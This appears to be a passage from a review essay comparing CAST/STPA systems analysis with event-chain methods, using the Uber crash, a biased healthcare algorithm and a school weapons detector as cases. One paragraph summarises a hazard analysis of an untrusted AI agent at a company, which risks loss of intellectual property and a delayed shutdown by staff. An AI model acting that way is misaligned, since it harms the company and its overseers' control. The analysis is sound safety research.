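Unlike the chain, CAST explains why people chose a poor proxy, approved it and failed to notice the results. This explanation leads to the other three recommendations, which matter because the engineers could replace cost with another bad proxy. Even the number of chronic conditions may be misleading if it comes from medical records. People who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses, so a new algorithm could underestimate their needs for much the same reason as the old one.

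Using the same count as feedback might not reveal the problem, because it would still leave out undiagnosed illnesses. A panel of doctors who knew the patients might notice it. This is a good argument for repairing how the organisation checks its algorithms as well as the algorithm that caused the harm.

The analysis of Incident 124 also fits two of the systems-theoretic predictions. The algorithm predicted costs, as its developers intended, so harm could occur without a malfunction. According to Walsh and Schulker, feedback about its effects on patients was missing. The case does not test the prediction about recurrence, because the slides do not describe what happened at a hospital that replaced only the algorithm.

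### How much of this is evidence?

One objection to this analysis is that public records rarely contain enough information to reconstruct a full control structure, so analysts have to infer much of it, as Pittaras and McGregor did with technical causes. Incident 124 is unusually well documented, but much of its analysis still depends on inference.

| Part of the analysis | Basis |
|---|---|
| Cost as a proxy, and the two thresholds | Facts about how the algorithm worked |
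| Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score | A retrospective analysis, with later confirmation |
| Death or injury as the loss | Inference from unequal access to care |
| The four controllers and their powers | A general picture of a health system, without named people or departments |
| Missing feedback | A plausible inference, since it took a retrospective analysis to expose the disparity |
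| The engineers' limited knowledge, and the doctors' trust and bias | Inference, with no interviews or internal documents cited |

The parts of the analysis that are also in the event chain have the best evidence, while the parts that only CAST supplies, such as why the administrators approved the algorithm, have much less. Those parts may be right, but they are best treated as hypotheses because the analysts had not examined the organisation from the inside.

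Walsh and Schulker's hypothesis that the engineers knew too little about the social context has some outside support. Kroll and colleagues describe developers who worried about bias but overlooked the proxy's effect, which is compatible with that hypothesis. Their account also suggests that asking engineers to pay more attention to bias would not have been enough.

Walsh and Schulker also hypothesize that the engineers lacked a better measure of medical need. This is harder to accept, because they recommend predicting the number of chronic conditions instead. The engineers may have had only insurance claims, which would point to a problem with access to data. Or they may have overlooked a better measure they could have used, which would point to a problem with how they designed the algorithm. An interview could probably settle which explanation is right.

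Analysts with better access can find much more. Leveson and colleagues interviewed fifty people from government agencies, laboratories, healthcare organisations and industry for a study of American laboratory data. They identified hundreds of unsafe actions and possible causes. They also found that oversight was split between agencies, which left gaps in regulation and made it unclear who was accountable. The control structure for Incident 124 stops at the hospital's administrators, so an analysis based on it could not find a similar problem with regulators.

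A second MIT study, published in 2025, examined health software at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, including tools that help doctors make decisions. It found seven systemic problems, including unused or delayed feedback, limited resources and unclear ownership of clinical rules. These findings make missing feedback a more plausible explanation for Incident 124, but they concern a different organisation, so they cannot show what happened in that case.

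Software can suggest possible explanations to fill the gaps. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* describes a 2024 demonstration in which Mylius used language models to infer candidate causes for a fault tree from incident reports. This could raise questions that an investigator would otherwise miss. But a language model working from the same news reports has no better evidence of what a manager was thinking, and readers may mistake its guesses for findings when they see them in a neat diagram.

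An analyst with only public records can still draw a useful control structure by marking each part as documented, inferred or unknown. For Incident 124, the link between the engineers and the algorithm would be documented, since they trained it on claims data. The doctors' trust in the algorithm would be inferred. Any regulatory oversight would be unknown, so it would be a priority for further investigation.

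### One hundred incidents

Walsh and Schulker also reviewed 100 incidents from the AI Incident Database. They started with entries already labeled under CSET's classification scheme and focused on tangible harms and near misses involving AI. They found 7 types of loss and 14 types of hazard.

The most common losses were death or injury and damage to property. These mostly involved AI systems that move, though some involved medical decisions. Loss of freedom and loss of income or benefits were also common, and mostly came from systems that help people make social, judicial or workplace decisions.

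The main hazards also differed by type of loss. For injury and property damage, a common hazard was failing to keep a minimum distance, which is also the main hazard in air traffic control. For lost freedom or income, it was imposing a penalty or withholding a benefit. Walsh and Schulker conclude that neither the losses nor the hazards are specific to AI.

This finding is useful because it suggests that existing safety rules may still apply. A benefits office should have a way to correct a wrongly withheld payment whether the mistake came from an algorithm or a clerk. But the result follows partly from the method. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to leave components out of their descriptions of losses and hazards. An analyst who follows that rule will write "the system withholds benefits from eligible people" instead of "the algorithm misclassifies eligible people". The hazard will then not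 look specific to AI even if its cause is.

Walsh and Schulker allow that the unsafe control actions, the scenarios behind them and the solutions may be specific to AI. The review therefore leaves open how often a model failure was the cause.

The choice of incidents also affects the results. The review concentrated on tangible harm and near misses, so injury and property damage were unsurprisingly common. A review of deepfakes and other intangible harms would probably produce a different list.

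Slides are also weak evidence for a review of this kind. They omit how the analysts chose incidents, who coded them and how far independent coders agreed. Walsh, Schulker and Davison (2025) presented the same findings under the same title six months earlier, so the two sets of slides count as one piece of evidence.

The slides apply CAST to only one incident, the one involving the healthcare algorithm. That case supports their conclusion that AI incidents "stem from more than just AI itself", but the review of 100 incidents does not show how many others had causes in the organisation.

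### Finding hazards before they cause harm

Analysts who use STPA during development can often ask the people building the system instead of relying on news reports. But they can still miss important causes if they draw the system's boundary in the wrong place. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine learning. Only two modelled the development process, and the other 29 covered only operation after deployment.

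A study with the narrower boundary could have included the hospital and its doctors in Incident 124, but not the engineers' decision to predict costs. So a systems-theoretic analysis will not necessarily include the most important organisational decisions. Qi and colleagues proposed a version called DeepSTPA, which adds control loops for preparing data and training the model. It also examines the model's individual layers, where an error may arise.

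Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) developed a more general guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems) in *From Silos to Systems*. They based it on three case studies, for which they gathered information in different ways.

| System | Who makes the decisions | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| A linear regression model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, in the Netherlands | A clinician, who receives the warning | A meeting with the developer and a data scientist, and a published paper |
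| A reinforcement learning system, which learns from rewards, for insulin doses in Canada | The system, which adjusts the dose automatically | Monthly meetings with two researchers over eight months |
| Text-to-image models that help artists plan videos | The artist, who writes the prompts and chooses what to publish | Eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people |

Rismani and colleagues kept the four steps of STPA but adapted each one. They included losses such as privacy, creativity and diversity alongside injury and damage. They also allowed a component's role to change. For example, the sepsis warning is only advice if clinicians may ignore it, but the software effectively becomes a controller if the hospital requires them to act on it. A diagram that always shows the clinician in charge would hide this change.

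Rismani and colleagues made fewer changes to the search for unsafe control actions. They found that the four standard questions still worked, but the answers often depended more on social circumstances than on technical timing. In the fourth step, they added scenarios in which a system's abilities change after an update, retraining or wider use, and the safeguards no longer fit.

Their clearest example of a hazard that other methods could miss is a clinician misdiagnosing a baby after misunderstanding a sepsis warning or trusting it too much. An audit of the model alone might find its accuracy acceptable. Suppose the model detects 90 of 100 infections, and clinicians working without it would have noticed 8 of the other 10 in time. If they start waiting for the warning before ordering tests, those 8 babies may get treatment too late. The audit would still score the model at 90%, because the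 danger comes from how clinicians respond to it.

The text-to-image study also found organisational causes. In one scenario, a company chooses a poor safety filter because the analyst responsible for safety requirements has too little time to review the data before the launch. In another, the people who build a model have no way to send feedback to those who collected its data. An audit of the finished filter could show that it let harmful images through, but not that the launch date had left the analyst too little time.

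The evidence that PHASE finds more than other methods is limited, because Rismani and colleagues judged most of the results themselves. The lead author did the analyses and checked the hazards against earlier research and with experts, and the co-authors reviewed them. Students on a graduate course tried the guideline and helped improve it. The researchers compared PHASE with an audit of the sepsis model by reasoning about what such an audit could miss, without running one.

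Rismani and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Control and feedback are an awkward way to describe people who make decisions together. The results also depend on the analysts' values and choices, and an analyst can leave out social causes as easily as include them. The researchers suggest having several people analyse the same system and compare their lists of hazards. The three systems also cannot represent every kind of AI, and none was an autonomous agent.

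In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied STPA to a published scenario in which an AI company uses an agent of unknown trustworthiness for research involving sensitive code. The aim was to show what STPA could add to the safety frameworks that leading AI companies publish. Mylius found that these frameworks describe workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts instead of a systematic method for identifying hazards.

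The analysis lists six types of loss, including legal violations and damage to the company's reputation, and concentrates on one, the loss of intellectual property. The control structure includes employees, monitoring software and AI models, so the analysis can cover human delays and errors as well as the agent's behaviour. For example, staff might shut the agent down too late, even if a safeguard had detected the problem. Most of the control actions could become unsafe in several ways.

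Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods "may" miss. This is Mylius's own judgement about a hypothetical deployment. In a stronger test, a separate group of experts would identify hazards in the same scenario in an ordinary workshop, and independent judges would compare their list with the STPA list.

The method also takes time, though perhaps not a prohibitive amount. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months to analyze the reliability of a service. Google estimated that finding the defects earlier would probably have let it prevent at least four major incidents. Mylius suggests that language models could take on more of the work that human experts do in these analyses.

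This study is also limited by its system boundary. Mylius analyses the agent's deployment but not the company's preparations for it, and treats the company as the whole system. Mylius can therefore identify a slow decision by the company's staff, but does not examine whether a regulator could have required them to act sooner.

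## Which approach explains incidents better?

Mylius, Rismani and colleagues, and Walsh and Schulker all used systems-theoretic methods, and none of them ran a full rival analysis of the same case. A fairer test applies both kinds of method to one incident and judges the results by criteria chosen in advance. Five criteria matter most:

- Fit: does the explanation account for what the record contains, including the order of events?
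- Agreement: do independent analysts who use the same method find the same causes?
- Prediction: does the method identify the causes of incidents that have not happened yet?
- Remedies: do its recommendations prevent more harm?
- Cost: how much time, information and training does it need?

Direct comparisons provide fairly good evidence that systems-theoretic methods focus more on organisations and governments and take longer. There is very little evidence about agreement or prediction. The comparisons also don't test the cascade model, because the rival methods differ from it. For example, a fault tree can end at a manager's decision, so a good result for fault trees doesn't show that harm begins with a model failure.

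### Eight analyses of the Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's automated test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

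- The automated system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, long enough for a car at 45 mph to travel about 113 metres. It never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.
- Uber had designed the system to rely on the operator, instead of emergency braking, once a collision was imminent.
- Uber had also turned off the collision warning and automatic emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.
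- The operator was looking down towards a phone. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor either the road or the automated system. It listed three contributing failures by Uber: poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators, and too little protection against automation complacency, which is people's tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

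The NTSB did not include the car's failure to recognise a pedestrian in the probable cause. It expected a system still in development to make mistakes, so it concentrated on whether Uber had protected people from them. A more accurate system would probably have prevented the crash, but Uber made its decisions about braking and supervision before the car misclassified the pedestrian.

The operator's distraction mattered, since the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. But Uber knew that people would be supervising an unfinished system, and it could have planned for their attention to lapse. Someone who reads only the probable cause could easily miss this and conclude that the crash was one employee's fault. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) warns that a human operator can become a "liability sink",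 taking the blame for outputs that other people's decisions produced.

In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues applied eight methods to this crash to choose one for a possible British road accident investigation branch. They checked whether each method covers six levels of a system, from equipment up to government, and seven principles about how accidents happen.

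| Method | What it produces | Levels covered (of 6) | Principles covered (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | A map of decisions and events at every level, linked by arrows | 6 | 6 |
| CAST | A control structure and the flaws in it | 6 | 5 |
| EAST-BL | Networks of tasks, people and information | 5 | 5 |
| Fault tree | The combinations of events that led to the crash | 4 | 5 |
| HFACS | A classification of failures based on the Swiss cheese model | 4 | 5 |
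| STEP | A timeline for each person or thing involved | 4 | 5 |
| FRAM | A network of functions and how they varied | 4 | 3 |
| Bow-tie | Causes on one side of a hazard and consequences on the other | 3 | 4 |

Stanton and colleagues recommended AcciMap, which they also rated the most practical. They thought CAST gave a fuller picture than linear methods but took a lot of time and knowledge. They also found CAST better suited to technical failures than to complex human and organisational ones, which is surprising because its supporters value it for including organisations.

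These scores are weak evidence about which method explains accidents best. Both the levels and the principles come from the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who also created AcciMap, and Stanton and colleagues acknowledge that this makes AcciMap's high score on the principles unsurprising. They also rated the methods' practicality themselves. A method's coverage shows only which levels it tells analysts to examine, and analysts could examine all six and still get the causes wrong.

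The eight analyses are more informative than the scores. The fault tree is an event-chain method, yet it includes organisational causes of the Uber crash. Engineers disabled the emergency braking because they feared the braking would make the car drive erratically, and the company had operators do repetitive work alone in eight-hour shifts. CAST adds causes further from the crash, including some that involve regulators and suppliers. Among them are the lack of government rules and industry standards for testing automated cars on public roads, and Volvo's willingness to let Uber disable the safety system.

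Some of the facts in these analyses were wrong, because Stanton and colleagues had only the NTSB's preliminary report and news articles. They wrote that the road was unlit and suggested better lighting, but the final report describes street lights illuminating the road. They also wrote that the automated system had identified the pedestrian on its third attempt, but according to the final report it never did. A better method would not have corrected either mistake.

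### Three analyses of a train derailment

*Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis* (Underwood and Waterson, 2013) compared three methods on an accident that already had a full official report. On 23 February 2007, an express train derailed near Grayrigg in north-west England, killing one passenger and seriously injuring 30 others. The bars holding part of a set of points in position had failed, so the rails forced the wheels into a narrowing gap. Five days earlier, a manager had volunteered to combine two inspections but forgot to check these points.

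The official investigators found more behind the accident than the one man's lapse that summary suggests. Limited access to the track and a shortage of staff had contributed to his decision to combine the inspections. Network Rail, the company responsible for the track, didn't fully understand how to maintain the points. Its staff then recorded the missed inspection as complete, which made it less likely that anyone would correct the mistake.

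Underwood and Waterson analysed the accident with CAST, AcciMap and a version of the Swiss cheese model that Australia's transport accident investigators use.

| | Swiss cheese version | AcciMap | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | About half as long as CAST | About half as long as CAST | About twice as long as either |
| Covers management and regulators | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shows missing feedback to managers | Not in its chart | Not in its chart | Yes |
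| Presentation | One diagram | One diagram | Several documents |
| Reliability, in the researchers' opinion | Moderate | Low | Moderate |

All three methods led the researchers to look beyond the forgotten inspection. CAST most encouraged them to examine feedback and the reasons for people's decisions, but its results were the hardest to communicate. Underwood and Waterson suggest that the Swiss cheese version may suit working investigators, CAST may suit academic researchers, and AcciMap could suit both.

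This fits the defence that Reason and colleagues published in 2006 better than it fits Leveson's criticism of Reason. They wrote that the Swiss cheese model describes conditions from different levels of a system coming together, and that they had never intended the picture of aligned holes to represent a strict sequence of causes and effects. Later versions of the model also allow for accidents without an active failure by someone on the front line. Reason and colleagues added that the model was never a detailed method of analysis, so it was unfair to criticise it for being vague.

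Underwood and Waterson's results support this defence, but investigators need a good method for applying the model. An investigator who uses the Swiss cheese model carelessly can still produce a simple line of failures. Underwood and Waterson also mention the opposite danger of applying the model too rigidly and blaming everything on senior management.

Underwood did both the Swiss cheese and CAST analyses, Waterson did the AcciMap, and they discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus. Their study therefore didn't test whether two people using CAST separately would find the same causes. Differences between AcciMap and the other methods may also partly reflect differences between the two researchers.

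### Do independent analysts agree?

Neither comparison measured agreement between independent analysts. Stanton and colleagues write that most of the eight methods have little or no evidence on reliability or validity, which they consider arguably the most important of their methodological criteria. Underwood and Waterson call their reliability ratings subjective because they did not test reliability.

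The two teams also disagree about AcciMap. Stanton and colleagues rated it among the best on methodological criteria, while Underwood and Waterson thought it was the least reliable of their three methods because it came with little guidance. Stanton and colleagues cite the derailment study to support their conclusion that AcciMap is superior, but that study recommended different methods for different users.

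Event-chain coding has an advantage here because *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* reports how well its coders agreed. They agreed only moderately on failure modes, but readers can use the figure to judge how far to trust the results. These comparisons include no similar figure for CAST, which doesn't mean that its users disagree more.

Measuring agreement is harder for CAST because analysts write their own descriptions instead of choosing from a list. If one analyst finds 12 causes of an incident, another finds 10, and 6 are the same, the overlap is 6 of 16 distinct causes, or 38%. But someone has to decide whether "managers lacked feedback" and "nobody told the managers" are the same cause. A strict judge might count only 3 shared causes, and the overlap would fall to 3 of 19, or 16%.

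### Which method finds more hazards in advance?

Experiments on finding hazards come closer to testing prediction. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015), 21 students used STPA and two older methods to write software safety requirements for train doors, anti-lock brakes, and equipment that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision.

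The two older methods, fault tree analysis and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), both rest on event-chain models. In FMEA, analysts list the ways each component could fail and trace the effects upwards through the system.

Students using STPA found more distinct safety requirements but took longer. Differences in how easy the methods were to understand, apply and use were not statistically significant, but with only 21 students, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

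These results favour STPA for finding software requirements, but Abdulkhaleq and Wagner counted the requirements without checking which ones would prevent accidents, so twenty minor requirements would score higher than five vital ones. The students may also have found more with STPA partly because they spent longer looking. An experiment that gave every group the same amount of time would help show how much of the difference came from the method itself.

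A second comparison found neither method clearly better. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) used FMEA on a system that warns a driver about an obstacle and brakes if the driver does not respond. Their results were similar to those of an earlier STPA analysis of the same system.

The two studies are compatible because Sulaman and colleagues compared the methods qualitatively on one system and did not aim to count which found more. Their version of FMEA also covered software defects, faulty communication between components and security breaches, as well as broken parts. A good modern event-chain method may therefore find much of what STPA finds, at least in a technical system.

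Neither study tested the main advantage that STAMP's supporters claim for AI incidents. The systems they examined consisted mostly of sensors, software and brakes, with no manager cutting staff and no regulator setting a deadline. An experiment on a hospital or a benefits office would be more relevant, because the organisation could contribute much more to harm.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also describe a case study in which Leveson and colleagues compared STPA with a standard aviation safety process on an aircraft's wheel brakes. STPA identified hazards that the aviation process left out, especially those involving software, people and operations. This suggests that STPA is more useful when the system includes its users. However, Leveson created STPA, and an independent team might have applied the aviation process differently.

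None of this work tests prediction directly. To do that, researchers would need to list hazards before a system went into use, wait for incidents, and compare the two. They would also have to count the hazards that never caused trouble, because a method that lists 200 hazards will probably match more incidents than one that lists 20, even if it is no better at identifying the important ones.

### Two explanations of a mistake at Google

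Ruben Barroso, an engineer at Google, compared the recommendations that two methods produced for one incident. In *CAST Analysis of a Google Maps Incident* (2025), a set of slides, he describes how Google imported American census data and gave cities in six states the wrong names. The incident resembles many AI incidents because bad data passed through automatic checks and reached the public, although no AI model was at fault.

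Google first used root cause analysis, which traces an incident to a few underlying causes. Google identified inadequate tools for evaluating the data and a poor choice of states to check. The improvement plan dealt with both.

CAST helped explain why these problems arose. The managers had assumed the data was equally good in every state. Google had never imported this kind of census data before, and the managers did not know that the standard checks were unsuitable for it. Growing datasets had also weakened the existing controls.

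The third area for improvement found through CAST was how Google responds to incidents. When users reported the wrong names, some staff began correcting cities by hand while others restored the old data automatically, and the two repairs conflicted. The root cause analysis had listed this conflict among the things that went wrong, but its improvement plan did not address it. CAST traced it to unclear responsibilities and to changes in the teams over time.

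Barroso concludes that CAST produced much better lessons and recommendations. The third improvement is a good reason to take this conclusion seriously, since a delay in repairing bad data could matter in many future incidents. But he gives no figures on whether the changes prevented any incidents. The CAST analysis also apparently came after the root cause analysis, so it could build on its findings.

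The simpler analysis could still have prevented most of the harm with little effort. With errors in six of the 50 states, Google would have had about a 51% chance of missing all of them if it had checked five states at random. Checking 20 states would have reduced that chance to about 4%. If wrong city names were the only concern, this might have been enough.

### A bag of crisps and an armed response

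In October 2025, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a bag of crisps for a gun. Two explanations of the incident can lead to different remedies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* lists "no human confirmation step" before the armed response as a contributing failure.

The school's account contradicts this. In a letter to families, which news organisations reported at the time, the principal wrote that the district's security staff had reviewed the alert and cancelled it after confirming there was no weapon. The principal had not realised the alert was cancelled and reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local police for support.

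If the principal's account is right, the school had a confirmation step and it worked. The failure came afterwards, when people who could call the police did not know that the alert had been cancelled. The principal had an interest in how families saw the incident, but the account includes an unflattering admission that the principal missed the cancellation. Records of when the system sent the alert, when staff cancelled it and when the officer called the police could confirm the sequence.

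| Explanation | What needed to change | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade model | The detector mistook crisps for a gun | A more accurate detector |
| Event chain based on the database coding | Nobody checked the alert | A human check before anyone calls the police |
| Control structure based on the principal's letter | The result of the check did not reach everyone who could act | Cancellations that go to everyone who received the alert, and a clear rule about who may call the police |

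An extra human check might not have fixed the problem, because reviewers had already given the right answer. Suppose a school district gets 1,000 false alerts a year. Reviewers cancel every one, but principals miss 1% of the cancellations and call the police, which leads to 10 unnecessary armed responses. A second reviewer who confirmed each cancellation would leave the total at 10. A detector with half as many false alerts would reduce it to 5. If better messages cut the share of missed cancellations to 0.1%, the total would fall to 1.

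The cascade model's remedy, a more accurate detector, would therefore help. Unlike better messages, it also protects students when reviewers make mistakes. A district could improve both the detector and the messages.

The cascade model explains the route less well. It treats each check as a place where an error either stops or continues, so an error that reviewers catch should go no further. Here the reviewers caught the error, but it still reached the police because the principal was acting on the same alert. A control structure can easily represent this because it shows both the reviewers and the principal, and what each knew.

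An investigator with an accurate timeline could also have found the missed cancellation without drawing a control structure, by adding an event to the chain in which the principal called the officer without knowing about the cancellation. The explanations differ mainly because they use different facts, rather than because they use different methods. An analyst who applied CAST to the database coding alone would have recommended a human check too.

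But an investigator using CAST would go on to ask why the principal received an alert before anyone had reviewed it, how the system announced cancellations, what the officer told the police, and whether anyone could have called them back. The principal's letter doesn't contain answers to most of these questions.

These questions also affect which remedy is safest. A rule that nobody may call the police until reviewers have finished would prevent some false alarms, but it would delay the response if a student really had a gun. A CAST analyst would treat armed police confronting an unarmed student as one hazard and a slow response to a real gun as another. The analyst would look for a remedy that reduced the first without making the second much worse. Sending cancellations to the principal and the police immediately would probably do this better than delaying every call.

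### When an explanation can fit anything

A control structure can include every event in a chain, plus the people, rules and information around those events, so it will fit any record at least as well as the chain does. Fit alone is therefore a poor way to choose between the two accounts, because an explanation that could fit any result gains little support from the one that occurs.

To see why, suppose that under the cascade model, the earliest cause of an incident has a 90% chance of lying in the AI model, with the other 10% divided equally among the individual, the organisation and the institution. Under a more flexible account, each of the four levels has a 25% chance.

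| Earliest cause | Probability under the cascade model | Probability under the flexible account | Which account the incident favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 90% | 25% | Cascade model, by 3.6 to 1 |
| Any one of the other levels | 3.3% | 25% | Flexible account, by 7.5 to 1 |

If seven of ten incidents began with the AI model, the evidence would favour the cascade model by about 19 to 1 (3.6⁷ / 7.5³), even though the flexible account is consistent with all ten. If only six did, the evidence would slightly favour the flexible account, by about 1.5 to 1. The cascade model makes a riskier prediction, so it gains more support if that prediction is correct.

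This comparison can't refute STAMP, because STAMP doesn't supply probabilities like these. A defender could argue that Leveson designed it to help people prevent accidents, not to forecast the level at which the next one will begin, and that it can be useful without making such forecasts.

That argument defends STAMP well as a tool, but less well as the better explanation of why incidents happen. To support the stronger claim, its defenders need predictions that could fail, and the best candidate is the prediction about recurrence. If replacing the model usually ended the harm, the control structure might still describe the incident correctly, but most of its extra detail would be unnecessary.

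A related criticism is that analysts find whatever their method tells them to look for. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) examined eight accident investigation manuals and called this "what you look for is what you find". All eight manuals relied on complex linear models, and the causes investigators found reflected those models' assumptions. The criticism therefore applies to event chains at least as much as to STAMP.

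In *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison* (2026), Appicharla analyses the Uber crash by combining psychological research on biased judgement with the Swiss cheese model and a method for finding management failures. The analysis identifies biases in how people managed risk and made decisions among the causes. Stanton and colleagues' CAST analysis of the same crash found mainly inadequate control. Both may be right, but an analyst who sets out to find biases or weak controls is likely to find some in any large organisation.

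Appicharla also warns about hindsight bias, people's tendency to exaggerate what others should have foreseen. This bias makes the problem worse for any method that searches widely. After an accident, every unread warning and unclear responsibility looks important, although the same conditions may have existed for years without causing harm. CAST is meant to reduce this bias by having analysts ask why each decision seemed reasonable at the time. This should make them fairer to the people involved, but it does not show which flaws made a difference.

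One way to test for this would be to give analysts some cases with well-documented organisational causes and others where a careful investigation had found a faulty component and nothing seriously wrong with the organisation. If analysts using CAST blamed the organisation equally often in both groups, their findings would reflect the method more than the accidents. The same test could show whether analysts using event chains blame components too often.

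### How much analysis is enough?

There is clearer evidence that CAST takes longer to use. It took Underwood and Waterson about twice as long as either of the other methods, because it has more steps and requires more information about the system. They think AcciMap would have taken about as long if they had added its two companion diagrams, which show who is involved and how they communicate. Much of the extra time therefore seems to come from doing a more thorough analysis, and another method with the same scope might not be any faster.

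CAST also has no obvious stopping point. An investigator who finds that a manager lacked feedback can ask why the company provided none, then why the regulator allowed this, and then why the government gave the regulator so little money. At Grayrigg, the official report did not contain enough information to trace long-term changes in the system or to show the national government's role.

Leveson can reply that event chains have the same problem. CAST helps somewhat with how widely to search, because the analyst includes whoever is responsible for controlling the hazard and can leave out the rest. At Grayrigg, this included Network Rail, which maintained the points, but not the separate company that maintained the train. CAST doesn't settle how far back in time to go. A practical rule would be to stop when further findings no longer change the recommendations.

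Event-chain methods have advantages for simple incidents. An investigator can often draw a timeline quickly, explain it to people with no safety training, and recommend a repair before the same thing happens again. Underwood and Waterson point out that working investigators face commercial and legal pressure to finish, and that lessons can arrive too late to be useful. A chain that leaves out the regulator may be good enough if the repair is cheap and nobody needs the regulator's help.

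Standard categories also make incidents easier to compare. If investigators of 500 incidents choose from the same list of causes, a researcher can see which causes are becoming more common. That is much harder with 500 control structures, each described in its own terms. The categories can hide causes that nobody thought to list, but researchers could find and add them by analyzing a few incidents in detail.

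Stanton and colleagues accept that Britain lacks the resources to fully analyse each of its roughly 1,700 road deaths a year. They suggest reserving thorough investigations for major collisions and for types of collision that keep happening. The same approach would suit AI incidents. A timeline would be enough for most of them, while severe or repeated incidents would justify CAST. If the school district corrected its alert system and police then responded to another cancelled alert, investigators would have good reason to look beyond the detector and the people who used it.
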